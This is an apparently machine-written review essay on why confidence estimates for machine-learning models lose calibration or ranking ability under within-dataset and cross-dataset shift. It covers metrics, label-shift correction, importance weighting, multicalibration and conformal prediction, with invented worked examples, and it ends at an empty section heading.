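# Confidence estimation on out-of-distribution inputs: how shifts within and between datasets make it unreliable

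## Confidence estimators and the ways their inputs can shift

Confidence estimation is the task of judging how likely a machine-learning model's prediction is to be correct. A clinic might act on a diagnostic model's output when the estimate is high and pass the case to a doctor when it is low. A question-answering system might decline to answer when the estimate is below some threshold. Both uses require estimates that remain reliable on the inputs the system receives in service, but those inputs often differ from the data engineers used to build and check the estimator. Engineers fit the estimator on a source distribution and then use it on a target distribution. An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a distribution other than the source.

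Much of the vocabulary here follows *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a study of computer vision systems. The task model is the model being judged, such as an image classifier or a language model. Each of its predictions has a correctness label, C, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confidence estimator is anything that scores how likely C is to be 1. In classification, a prediction is right if it matches the true answer, but in other tasks someone has to choose a threshold. For depth estimation, where a model predicts how far away each pixel of a photograph lies, Qu and colleagues count a pixel as correct if the predicted distance is less than 25% off. The label depends on the task model as well as the input, because different models make different mistakes.

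### Three families of estimator

The estimator that takes the least computation is the task model's own top probability. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The largest probability serves as the confidence score. Ordinary training inflates this score. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) point out that the usual training loss reaches its minimum only when the model puts probability 1 on the right label of every training example, so training keeps enlarging the logits after the model classifies those examples correctly. As they trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, its probabilities on misclassified test images grew steadily more concentrated on the wrong class.

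A second family consists of separately trained estimators. ConfidNet leaves the task model fixed and trains an additional network to predict the probability that the task model gave to the true class, which developers can compute during training but not in use. Calibrators, the second type, are much smaller. Platt scaling, for two-class models, passes the logit z through σ(az + b), where σ is the logistic function and a and b are fitted constants. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax. Choosing a, b or T on labelled held-out data is called recalibration. Probes, the third type, are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations; *Legible Failures* (2026) fits one once, freezes it and compares it with the model's own confidence. Any estimator that learns to recognise errors needs examples of them, and accurate task models make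 few. In one set of street scenes that Qu and colleagues used for training, 99.8% of predictions were correct.

The remaining family of estimators measures agreement among several predictions for the same input. An ensemble averages the probabilities of networks trained from different random starting points, and the average is less extreme where the networks disagree. Dropout gets a similar effect from one network by running the same input through it many times with random units switched off on each pass. With a model that generates outputs, one can draw several samples and measure how much they vary. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this with a robot's proposed actions as a baseline for its own method. Agreement is indirect evidence that a prediction is correct, since networks trained on the same data can make the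 same mistake.

### Measuring calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies: of the predictions scored 0.8, 80% are correct. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N predictions into bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions n in the bin:

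ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

A calibration error of zero is perfect. Mukhoti and colleagues note that the top confidence bins dominate the result because trained networks give most of their predictions very high scores.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between predicted probabilities and outcomes. For a single confidence score s it comes to the mean of (s − C)², and lower is better. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, use the version that runs over all classes, and give its decomposition:

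Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

In the Brier score, uncertainty is how mixed the outcomes themselves are, resolution is how far individual predictions depart from the overall average, and reliability is the calibration error. A good score therefore depends partly on matching observed frequencies and partly on distinguishing between cases.

AUROC looks only at order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The risk-coverage curve puts the same ordering to work in selective prediction, where a system answers only when the score reaches a threshold τ:

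Coverage(τ) = predictions with s ≥ τ / all predictions

Risk(τ) = wrong predictions with s ≥ τ / predictions with s ≥ τ

Lowering the confidence threshold τ traces the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) is the error rate among answered inputs, averaged over coverage levels.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue for AURC over AUROC because some estimators change the task model and therefore which predictions are wrong. On CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than a dropout estimator but a worse AURC. Training with dropout had made the classifier more accurate, so fewer errors went undetected overall, even though the confidence scores separated errors from correct predictions less well. A drawback of AURC is that a change in it may come from the task model, the estimator or both.

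An invented example shows that an estimator can do well on calibration and badly on ranking, or the reverse. A task model gets 80 of 100 source inputs right and 50 of 100 target inputs right. Estimator A scores every prediction 0.80. Estimator B scores every correct prediction 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97. With ten equal bins for ECE, the results are as follows.

| Estimator and data | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
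|---|---|---|---|
| A, source | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| A, target | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| B, source | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| B, target | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1.0 |

On the source, A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which predictions to trust. Ovadia and colleagues give the same warning about ECE, noting that a model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input is calibrated but uninformative. B separates right from wrong predictions perfectly, but its score of 0.97 can't be read as a 97% chance of being correct, because every prediction with that score is wrong. On the target, both estimators rank predictions as well as they did on the source, but both are less well calibrated because accuracy fell and the scores did not. The Brier score favours A on both datasets, which is a reason not to rely on it alone to tell whether calibration or ranking has failed.

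Calibration and ranking are also independent in real systems. Computer arithmetic rounds very high probabilities to exactly 1, which barely changes the scores but erases the order among them. Jaeger and colleagues found that one image classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.86 to 0.95 when they computed the softmax at 64-bit instead of 32-bit precision. Conversely, *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) reports earlier findings that models adjusted for better calibration do not detect their own errors well. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same T, illustrates why. With two classes, it leaves all predictions in the same order of confidence, so AUROC cannot change. With more classes, some predictions may swap places, but the procedure is not designed to improve ranking.

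Whether calibration or ranking matters depends on how the scores are used. A doctor who reads "90%" on a screen needs calibration, while a system that only filters out doubtful cases needs good ranking. Jaeger and colleagues observe that the designers of such a system can choose a threshold on labelled validation data, say one that leaves at most 5% errors, without calibrated scores. But a threshold chosen on the source may not give the intended error rate on the target, even if the ranking there is good. In Jaeger and colleagues' test of such thresholds, with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, the error rate stayed within the limit on ordinary test images but began to exceed it as they corrupted the images more heavily.

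### What can change between source and target

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The useful distinctions between kinds of shift depend on which part of that distribution changes.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not. Examples include noise, blur, a new season in satellite pictures, and a move from photographs to cartoons. The shift can also come from new varieties of a familiar class, as a classifier trained to tell apes from bears may be given a species of ape that was absent from its training set. Because the task model is also fixed, its chance of being right on a given input stays the same, but kinds of input that were rare when developers fitted the estimator may become common.

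The share of errors can change too. Prior probability shift, or label shift, occurs when the frequency of each class changes while the inputs within each class look the same as before. For a confidence estimator the classes that matter are "correct" and "wrong", so a drop in the task model's accuracy is a label shift for the estimator. Qu and colleagues therefore treat a shift in C and a shift in the inputs as two problems. In the simplest case, where correct predictions still look like the old correct ones and wrong predictions like the old wrong ones, Bayes' theorem corrects the scores by multiplying the odds of being correct by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. If accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, a score of 0.90 should become 0.60 and a score of 0.99 should become about 0.94. The uncorrected scores still rank predictions in the right order, but they are no longer calibrated.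 The correction requires the accuracy on the target, which someone has to measure or estimate.

A change in the relationship between input and answer, usually called concept shift, is harder to handle. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes one form of it, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same but the probability of each class given the input may differ. For example, the right answer to a question about who holds a public office may change after an election. When it does, a fixed model still gives the same prediction and score for the same question, but the correctness label flips from 1 to 0. A score computed only from the input and a fixed model cannot reflect this change.

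Finally, an input may belong to a class the task model has never seen. If the ape-and-bear classifier is shown a meerkat or a house number, none of its options is correct, so every prediction is wrong and the only well-calibrated score is zero. AUROC is undefined on a test set of only such inputs, because there are no correct predictions to compare with the wrong ones. Experimenters therefore mix these inputs with familiar ones.

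*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the usual definitions of covariate shift and prior probability shift overlap, and adds a condition to separate them. Under the assumptions in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), nobody can tell the two apart from the data alone. An engineer who sees unfamiliar inputs may not be able to tell which kind of shift is occurring, and therefore which correction applies.

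### Shift within a dataset and between datasets

Much of the experimental work is instead organised by where the shift occurs. Within-dataset shift is a difference between parts or altered versions of one dataset, such as clear and foggy versions of the same street scenes, or earlier and later years of the same records. Cross-dataset shift is a difference between separately collected datasets, such as those from two cities, benchmarks or hospitals. Either may involve any of the changes described above. Adding fog is close to a pure covariate shift, while moving to another city's dataset is likely to change the cameras, the streets, the share of errors and possibly the labelling rules at once.

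Qu and colleagues write that inputs can shift even within a single dataset, but that such shifts are usually "more severe between different datasets", such as between existing training sets and the inputs a system receives in real-world use. The second claim is plausible because separate datasets tend to differ in several respects at once. But Qu and colleagues offer it as a general remark, and the reference they cite supports only the claim that shifts occur within a dataset.

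*Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* (Matsuura and Harada, 2019) shows why the line between within-dataset and cross-dataset shifts is blurred. The paper uses "domain" to mean an underlying data distribution, and most datasets, especially those gathered from the web, mix several domains without labelling them. An image search for "dog", for example, returns close-ups of faces, photographs of whole animals outdoors, and drawings. Of the paper's two test collections, PACS is a single benchmark containing photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS joins four separately collected datasets of photographs. By the definitions above, going from photographs to sketches in PACS is a within-dataset shift and going from one part of VLCS to another is a cross-dataset shift, yet Matsuura and Harada suggest that differences of style may be the more severe.

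A dataset is whatever someone decided to collect and publish together. If PACS had been released as four separately named datasets, the same images would count as a cross-dataset test. The domain labels people assign also may not mark the divisions that matter to a model. Matsuura and Harada grouped training images automatically, using statistics of the network's features that reflect visual style, and their classifiers did better with those groups than with the human-assigned ones. Qu and colleagues use the same technique to create artificial shifts within a single training set, dividing it into six clusters and training on one while testing on another. Whether a shift is within or between datasets is a reasonable first guide to its size, but judging the severity of a particular shift requires examining it.

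### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Confidence estimation is easy to confuse with out-of-distribution detection, which means identifying inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. A classifier may label a slightly blurred or foggy image correctly, and it also makes mistakes on images just like those in its training set. The book *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore goes too far when it introduces detection by stating that a model given an input it was not trained on "will answer incorrectly".

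*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and the ideal monitor as one that rejects everything outside that set. Two models trained on the same data will generally have different scopes, so a monitor that is ideal for one need not be ideal for the other. Labeling inputs only as "familiar" or "unfamiliar" misses this difference, because the labels are the same for both models. Jaeger and colleagues note that the standard test for detectors rewards high confidence on familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong, which is the opposite of what a user worried about errors would want.

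The signals used to detect out-of-distribution inputs can also be unreliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty about which label fits from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A familiar image can be ambiguous between two classes, and a model can confidently assign an unfamiliar image to a known class. For example, a model that has learned only to tell trucks from cars may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. Measuring distance from the training data in the network's internal features can fail too. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used a common distance measure to detect dogs. It achieved an AUROC (here the chance of ranking a dog as stranger than a familiar image) of 0.537,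 barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, because training had never required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

A detector can measure novelty accurately and still predict errors poorly. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, novelty-based detectors for robot-control models gave very uneven results across task groups, and the paper's explanation is that successful runs may also stray from the familiar data. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for out-of-distribution detection were generally unsatisfactory at detecting failures. The two tasks coincide for inputs from unseen classes, where every prediction is wrong by construction. But across the broad range of covariate shifts, a detector that flags every unusual input will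 discard many correct answers.

### How handling shift became a requirement

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues argued that evaluating a model's uncertainty is most meaningful under distribution shift. Recalibration works well when test data resemble the data used to fit it but can fail under even mild shifts, and shifts are normal once a system is in use. An online platform's traffic, for example, varies with the hour, the season and whatever is popular that week. They also argued that as inputs drift away from the training data and accuracy falls, confidence should fall too, so that users can see the deterioration and the system can abstain. On their benchmark of image, text and advertising data, good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee this.

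Mukhoti and colleagues made the same demand the following year, writing that a perfectly calibrated model should have low confidence whenever it misclassifies, including on out-of-distribution data. Taken literally, this requires more than calibration. A perfectly calibrated model is still wrong on a fifth of the predictions it scores at 0.8, and giving every error a low score depends on ranking errors below correct predictions. Their test instead measured detection, meaning how well the spread of a model's probabilities separated ordinary CIFAR-10 images from house numbers and from noisy versions of CIFAR-10 images. A low score on a noisy image counts as a success in this test, whether or not the classifier recognised what was in it.

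In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) sought confidence scores that match accuracy throughout a model's use in settings such as medicine and industry, including every stage of a gradual drift. They distinguished this aim from detecting inputs that are already far outside the training distribution. They traced the weakness of existing calibration to the practice of fitting calibrators on validation data from the training distribution, which provides no information about other distributions. Collecting validation data for every possible drift is infeasible because an input with D dimensions can move in any of 2^D directions and by any amount.

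In 2022, Qu and colleagues cited both of these papers to argue that handling out-of-distribution inputs is important for confidence estimation. They extended the point to separately trained estimators, which they expected to perform badly on such inputs unless trained to handle them. The argument they inherited is that deployment data differ from training data, task models make more errors where the data differ, and an estimator tuned on familiar data has been tested least on those inputs. The problem is worse when the task model makes only two errors per thousand predictions on the source set, because the estimator then sees hardly any failures even on familiar data.

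The four papers, however, measured three different properties of confidence scores. Ovadia et al. and Tomani et al. tested whether scores still matched accuracy under shift, Mukhoti et al. tested whether scores could be used to detect a shift, and Qu et al. tested how well scores ranked better predictions above worse ones. Loss of calibration does not imply loss of ranking ability, as estimator B in the table shows, so the claim that trained estimators lose their ability to rank predictions on new data needs separate evidence.

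## What theory says about when confidence carries over

Whether calibration survives a shift comes down to one comparison. Write a(s) for the task model's accuracy on the inputs that receive score s. On the source, a calibrated estimator satisfies a(s) = s at every score. It can satisfy the same equation on the target only if accuracy at each score is the same in both places:

accuracy at score s on the target = accuracy at score s on the source

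This condition includes neither overall accuracy nor any measure of how different the inputs look. But if a score of 0.6 goes with 80% accuracy on one question set and 45% on another, no single accuracy estimate for that score can be right for both.

### One score covers many inputs

Covariate shift might seem harmless here, since it changes neither an input's score nor p(x), the chance that the task model is right on input x. But many inputs share each score, so a(s) is an average:

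a(s) = average of p(x) over the inputs with score s

Accuracy at a given confidence is an average over the inputs that receive that confidence, so it depends on how often each one occurs. Suppose an estimator gives 0.9 both to inputs the model nearly always gets right and to inputs it gets right half the time. If the harder inputs make up a larger share of those scored 0.9 in the target dataset, accuracy at 0.9 will be lower there, even though the estimator's score and the model's chance of being right are the same for each input.

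Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, accuracy at a given score carries over if and only if the average of p(x) over source inputs with that score equals the average over target inputs with that score. The short proof uses the law of total probability to write accuracy at a score as this average for each dataset, with the same p(x) in both. The condition is weaker than requiring source and target inputs to have the same distribution, which many methods of adapting to a new dataset try to achieve.

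Their example of a harmless shift uses single numbers as inputs, centred on −0.5 in the source and +0.5 in the target. The score for one class is 1 − 0.25x², and the true probability of that class is 1 − 0.5|x|. Neither depends on the sign of x. The inputs 1 and −1 both have a score of 0.75 and a true probability of 0.5, so the score is 0.25 too high for both. Changing the proportions of the two inputs therefore doesn't change the error at that score, which is the same on both datasets.

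Real datasets rarely balance out like this. When Dong and colleagues calibrated image classifiers on source data, ECE was about 1.5% on two sets of digits and 16% on a third. For a classifier calibrated on ImageNet photographs, ECE was about 1.5% on photographs and 56% on sketches of the same classes.

A calibrated estimator stays calibrated when the mix of inputs changes if all inputs with the same score have the same chance of a correct prediction. Pampari and Ermon (2020) similarly argue in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* that a classifier that had learned the true relationship between inputs and labels would be calibrated on both source and target. Calibration on the source is much weaker evidence that confidence will carry over, because an estimator can be calibrated there while giving the same score to inputs of very different difficulty.

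### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a task model answers 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, and an estimator scores each answer either 0.9 or 0.6.

| Dataset | Correct at 0.9 | Correct at 0.6 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 540 of 600 | 240 of 400 | 78% | 0 | 0.71 |
| Target A | 270 of 300 | 420 of 700 | 69% | 0 | 0.65 |
| Target B | 210 of 300 | 280 of 700 | 49% | 0.20 | 0.63 |

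The source AUROC comes from comparing each of the 780 correct answers with each of the 220 wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher score in 540 × 160 pairs. The two tie in 540 × 60 + 240 × 160 pairs, and each tie counts as half.

On target A the task model is less accurate, but the estimator is still perfectly calibrated. Target A has more questions whose answers get a score of 0.6, and the model still gets 60% of them right. AUROC falls because more answers now share one score, and the estimator cannot separate right from wrong among them. A fall in AUROC from one dataset to another therefore doesn't prove that a given score now corresponds to a different accuracy.

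On target B, accuracy at both scores is 20 percentage points lower than on the source, so both scores are too high by 0.20. Ranking is hardly worse than on target A, because answers scored 0.9 are still right more often than answers scored 0.6.

Covariate shift alone can produce target B. Suppose every question is either routine or a trick question. Among answers scored 0.9, the model gets 95% of routine questions and 45% of trick questions right. Among answers scored 0.6, it gets 65% and 15% right. If nine in ten source questions at each score are routine, overall accuracy is 90% at the higher score and 60% at the lower. If only half of the target questions at each score are routine, overall accuracy falls to 70% and 40%.

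The ranking could also reverse if the mix of questions changed differently at each score. If all the questions scored 0.9 were trick questions and all those scored 0.6 were routine, accuracy would be 45% at 0.9 and 65% at 0.6. With 300 answers at 0.9 and 700 at 0.6, as before, AUROC would be 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

### Correcting for a changed error rate

When the task model's accuracy changes, the simplest repair is the Bayes correction for label shift, which rescales the odds behind every score:

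new odds = old odds × (target odds of being correct / source odds of being correct)

When the task model's accuracy changes, a confidence score can be corrected by multiplying its odds by the new odds of a correct answer and dividing by the old ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on evaluating medical classifiers, calls this odds multiplication. For example, if the estimator was fitted where the task model was 80% accurate (odds of 4) and is now used where accuracy is 45% (odds of about 0.82), a score of 0.6 (odds of 1.5) has corrected odds of 1.5 × 0.82 / 4, or about 0.31, which is a score of about 0.23. The correction works only if the original scores were calibrated, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers often need calibrating first because their probabilities are too high.

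The more demanding assumption is label shift, which means that correct and wrong predictions are each distributed as they were on the source. The invented datasets show what happens when this assumption fails. On target B, the correction uses the true accuracy of 49% and lowers 0.9 to 0.71, which is nearly right, and 0.6 to 0.29, when it should be 0.40. ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.08. On target A, the scores were already calibrated and the correction raises ECE from 0 to about 0.10, so a drop in accuracy alone is not enough reason to lower the scores.

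The label shift assumption may not hold for confidence estimation in general. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* observes that label shift makes sense when the label gives rise to the input, as a disease gives rise to symptoms. It calls the idea incoherent in weather forecasting, where today's conditions lead to tomorrow's rain. Correctness is like the rain in this respect, because whether an answer is right depends on the question. The assumption does hold if someone selects questions by correctness itself, for instance by randomly dropping half the questions the model answered correctly to make a test set harder.

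The correction also needs the target accuracy, which is usually unknown. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of estimating class rates from unlabelled target data. One approach compares a classifier's outputs on the target with its outputs for each class on the source. In the invented example, 69% of the correct source answers and 27% of the wrong ones scored 0.9. On both targets, 30% of answers scored 0.9. Under the label-shift assumption, that share implies an accuracy of about 7%, whereas the true accuracies are 69% and 49%.

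Every class in the target data must also occur in the source data. Confidence estimation has only two classes, correct and wrong, so this is easy to satisfy in principle, but a source with very few errors comes close to violating it. For example, Qu and colleagues' task model was 99.8% accurate on the street scenes. If these were the source and accuracy on the target were 90%, each source error would get 50 times its original weight.

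### Reweighting the source data

Importance weighting tackles covariate shift by making the labelled source data imitate the target. Each source example gets a weight equal to the density ratio, which is how common such an input is on the target divided by how common it is on the source:

w(x) = target density at x / source density at x

Pampari and Ermon apply these weights to the loss that a recalibration method minimises. Under covariate shift, the average weighted loss on the source equals the average unweighted loss on the target, so one can fit a method such as temperature scaling to the target without target labels. This does not guarantee calibration, because a single temperature may be too crude to calibrate the model on the target even when the weights are exact.

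In the worked example, moving from the source to target B gives routine questions a weight of 0.28 and trick questions a weight of 2.5 when they are scored 0.9, and weights of 0.97 and 8.75 when they are scored 0.6. Source accuracy recomputed with these weights is 70% for questions scored 0.9 and 40% for those scored 0.6, exactly matching the target. But the source has only 40 trick questions scored 0.6, and their labels, each counted almost nine times, make up half the weight in the 40% estimate. A few lucky answers among them would distort the result, and the variance grows as source and target diverge.

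Pampari and Ermon first tested the method with known weights. They used images from two CIFAR-10 classes and changed the class proportions from 1:4 to 4:1. Temperature scaling fitted to unweighted source data had an ECE of 0.124 on the target. Weighting reduced this to 0.030, close to the 0.027 obtained with target labels.

In practice the weights have to be estimated, typically by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and converting its probabilities into ratios. Pampari and Ermon got mixed results with estimated weights. On a collection of office objects, going from high-resolution camera photographs to Amazon product images, weighting cut the ECE of Platt scaling from 0.278 to 0.060. In the opposite direction it raised ECE from 0.082 to 0.125, while the classifier without recalibration had an ECE of 0.038. They suggest that the large imbalance in dataset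 sizes may have led to poor weights, or that there were too few examples for calibration. When they added noise to correct weights, the method could also do worse than doing nothing.

*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) examines when recalibration can be guaranteed to work for any data distribution. It covers yes-or-no outcomes, which fits the correctness label. Platt scaling and temperature scaling cannot have such a guarantee, even without any shift and with unlimited calibration data. These methods map distinct scores to distinct scores, and when scores are continuous, hardly any two examples share one, so the accuracy at an exact score can't be estimated. Grouping scores into bins avoids this problem because many examples then share a value.

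For binned scores under covariate shift, Gupta and colleagues prove a guarantee that applies if the weights are known and lie between a positive lower limit L and an upper limit U. With n labelled source examples and B bins of roughly equal size, the weighted estimate of target accuracy in every bin is off by at most

constant × (U/L)² × √(B ln(6B/α) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − α, provided n is large enough. More data shrinks the error, but a wide range of weights inflates the bound quickly. In the worked example U/L is 8.75/0.28, or about 31.5, so the bound is nearly 1,000 times larger than it would be with no shift. This is a worst case, and the real error may be far smaller.

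If the weights are unknown but an estimate of them converges to the truth as unlabelled data accumulate, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. If they are unknown and can be arbitrarily ill-behaved, Gupta and colleagues call the problem "hopeless". The difficulty shifts from calibration to estimating the weights, which always requires assumptions about the data.

Separately collected datasets may not overlap fully. Where target inputs fall outside the source data, the density ratio involves division by zero, and there are no source labels to reweight. A classifier trained to distinguish two cities' street photographs may do so almost perfectly from differences between the cameras alone, which pushes the estimated weights towards zero for nearly every source image. Pampari and Ermon reduce the problem by estimating the ratio from features trained to be similar across the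 two datasets, though they acknowledge that some of the gap remains. Their method also introduces a new risk, because inputs with similar features may still differ in how likely the task model is to get them right.

### Calibration on many groups at once

Importance weighting has to be redone for each new target. Multicalibration, an idea from research on fairness, tries to prepare for many targets in advance by requiring calibration within a whole collection of overlapping groups. For every grouping function h in the collection, the estimator must satisfy

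average of h(x) × (C − s) over source inputs with score s = 0

where C is the correctness label. If h is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this is ordinary calibration within that group. A function with other values gives some inputs more influence than others.

The estimator in the worked example is calibrated on the source overall, but not on trick and routine questions separately. Among trick questions scored 0.9, only 45% of answers are correct. An estimator would stay calibrated for any mixture of trick and routine questions if it gave those trick questions 0.45 and the routine questions in the same group 0.95, and also scored the two types in the 0.6 group by their separate accuracies.

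Density ratios explain why this works more generally. Under covariate shift, the average of C − s over target inputs with a given score equals the average of w(x) × (C − s) over source inputs with that score, up to a constant factor, where w(x) is the density ratio. If w is one of the grouping functions, that average is already zero, so the target doesn't have to be known in advance. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) credits this transfer result to earlier work by Kim and colleagues.

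*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) bounds the target error when the true density ratio is not among the functions on which the predictor is multicalibrated. The bound grows with the distance between the ratio and those functions. The error can also be larger for rare groups. If the remaining error on the source is at most α and a group makes up a share q of the source, the error on a target consisting only of that group may reach α/q. For example, if α is 0.01 and the group makes up a tenth of the source, the error may reach 0.10.

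The usual training procedure for multicalibration repeatedly searches for the group with the largest remaining error and adjusts the predictions to reduce it. In Ye and Li's simulations, dividing the data into more groups and finer score ranges improved calibration but could slightly worsen overall prediction error, especially when many of the resulting cells were small. The functions chosen for the search must also be able to represent future shifts. If no feature in the search distinguishes trick questions from routine ones, multicalibration does not protect against a target dataset full of trick questions.

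Wu and colleagues extend the idea to shifts that change how the answer depends on the input. Their grouping functions may depend on the answer as well as the input, so they can represent a target in which the same input has a different chance of each answer. If the collection of grouping functions includes the ratios for all the targets of interest, remapping a multicalibrated predictor's scores can reduce its squared error on each of those targets at most slightly. A perfectly multicalibrated predictor would need no recalibration on any of them.

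Such a predictor may not exist in any useful form. Under covariate shift, the true probability of each outcome given the input always satisfies the requirement, but this is no longer guaranteed when the groups depend on outcomes. Wu and colleagues give an extreme case in which the grouping function equals the outcome itself, so the predictor would have to predict every outcome exactly. The question about who holds a public office raises a similar problem, since no single score for it can be calibrated both before and after an election that changes the answer.

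An estimator can still limit itself to information whose relationship to the outcome is stable, a property Wu and colleagues prove equivalent to their form of multicalibration. For example, it might have to ignore question length if long questions are easy in one dataset and hard in another. Its scores would then be steadier across datasets but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones within each.

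### Prediction sets with a safety margin

Another approach returns a set of answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability, instead of a probability for a single answer. The standard method, conformal prediction, measures how badly the model's outputs fit the true answers on held-out data and picks a cut-off that 90% of those answers meet. The set for a new input contains every answer that meets the cut-off. This requires no assumptions about the model, but new inputs must come from the same distribution as the held-out data.

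Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, show how fragile that requirement is. On nine regression datasets, they gave more weight to test points towards one end of the direction in which the inputs varied most. Intervals designed to contain the true value 95% of the time often fell short of that rate, sometimes by a wide margin, even when the weights changed only slightly.

Their remedy is to choose a stricter cut-off that works for every shift up to a given size. They measure size with a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For one common choice, half the average of (w − 1)² over the source, where w is the density ratio, a shift of size ρ can reduce coverage from β to no less than

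β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

Keeping 90% coverage for every shift up to size ρ = 0.05 therefore requires aiming for about 96% on the source. The change in question types between the source and target B has a size of about 1.4, which would require 99.7%. At that level, the sets may have to include so many answers that they are of little use. Using a finite held-out sample also lowers coverage slightly, but this loss shrinks as the sample grows.

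This guarantee covers changes in the link between inputs and answers as well as changes in the inputs, while importance weighting covers only changes in the inputs. But the guarantee applies to average coverage over the whole target. Coverage can fall below 90% for particular kinds of input, and an answer with a higher confidence score isn't guaranteed to be more likely to be right. The guarantee also fails if the true shift exceeds the chosen ρ. Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating a plausible shift size from variation within the available data, and describe the method as heuristic.

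### Confidence far from the training data

All these methods depend on some connection between the target and the labelled source data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, examined how a common kind of neural network behaves without one. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each.

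When an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number t, the point tx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. There, each logit changes linearly with t, so the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps widening and the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical linear parts in a region, a condition they expect ordinary trained networks to meet.

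Temperature scaling cannot prevent arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. If the gap between two logits equals t, confidence reaches 0.99995 at t = 10, and dividing the logits by 2 only moves that point to t = 20. The architecture causes the problem, since networks built from radial basis functions, whose units respond only near particular training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a smaller change, which is to add a class whose probability comes to dominate those of the original classes far from the data, and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes there.

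The theorem shows that a standard network's confidence does not automatically decline with distance from its training data, but it is less relevant to real shifts than the paper's title suggests. It concerns inputs scaled up without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so images cannot be scaled this way, and Hein and colleagues note that the result does not directly apply to them. Real shifts, such as photographs from another city, also do not resemble this kind of scaling.

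### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Unlabelled target inputs are enough to detect a change in the mix of inputs and, with enough overlap between source and target, to estimate density ratios. Checking whether p(x), the chance of a correct prediction on a given input, has stayed the same requires target labels, so Dong and colleagues have to assume that it has. To apply their condition, they train an additional classifier on source labels to predict correctness, then average its predictions over the target. When a target input is unlike anything in the source, this classifier's prediction is itself a confidence estimate on an out-of-distribution input.

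Limits on the size of a shift are no easier to verify. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, proves that a detector's false-alarm rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new documents. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance between the inputs of the source and target B is 0.40, which would raise a 5% limit on false alarms to 45%. For datasets that do not overlap, the distance is 1, which leaves no guarantee. The bound holds even when the distance is unknown, but according to the paper, a small sample of new documents cannot certify the distance without restrictions on what those documents may be like.

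Targets A and B both have 300 answers scored 0.9 and 700 scored 0.6, so monitoring the scores could not distinguish target A, which is calibrated, from target B, where every score is 0.20 too high. Labeling 100 of the answers scored 0.9 on each target would be enough to tell them apart, because about 90 would be correct on target A and about 70 on target B, a difference several times larger than the sampling error.

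## Image classifiers tested on altered and newly collected images

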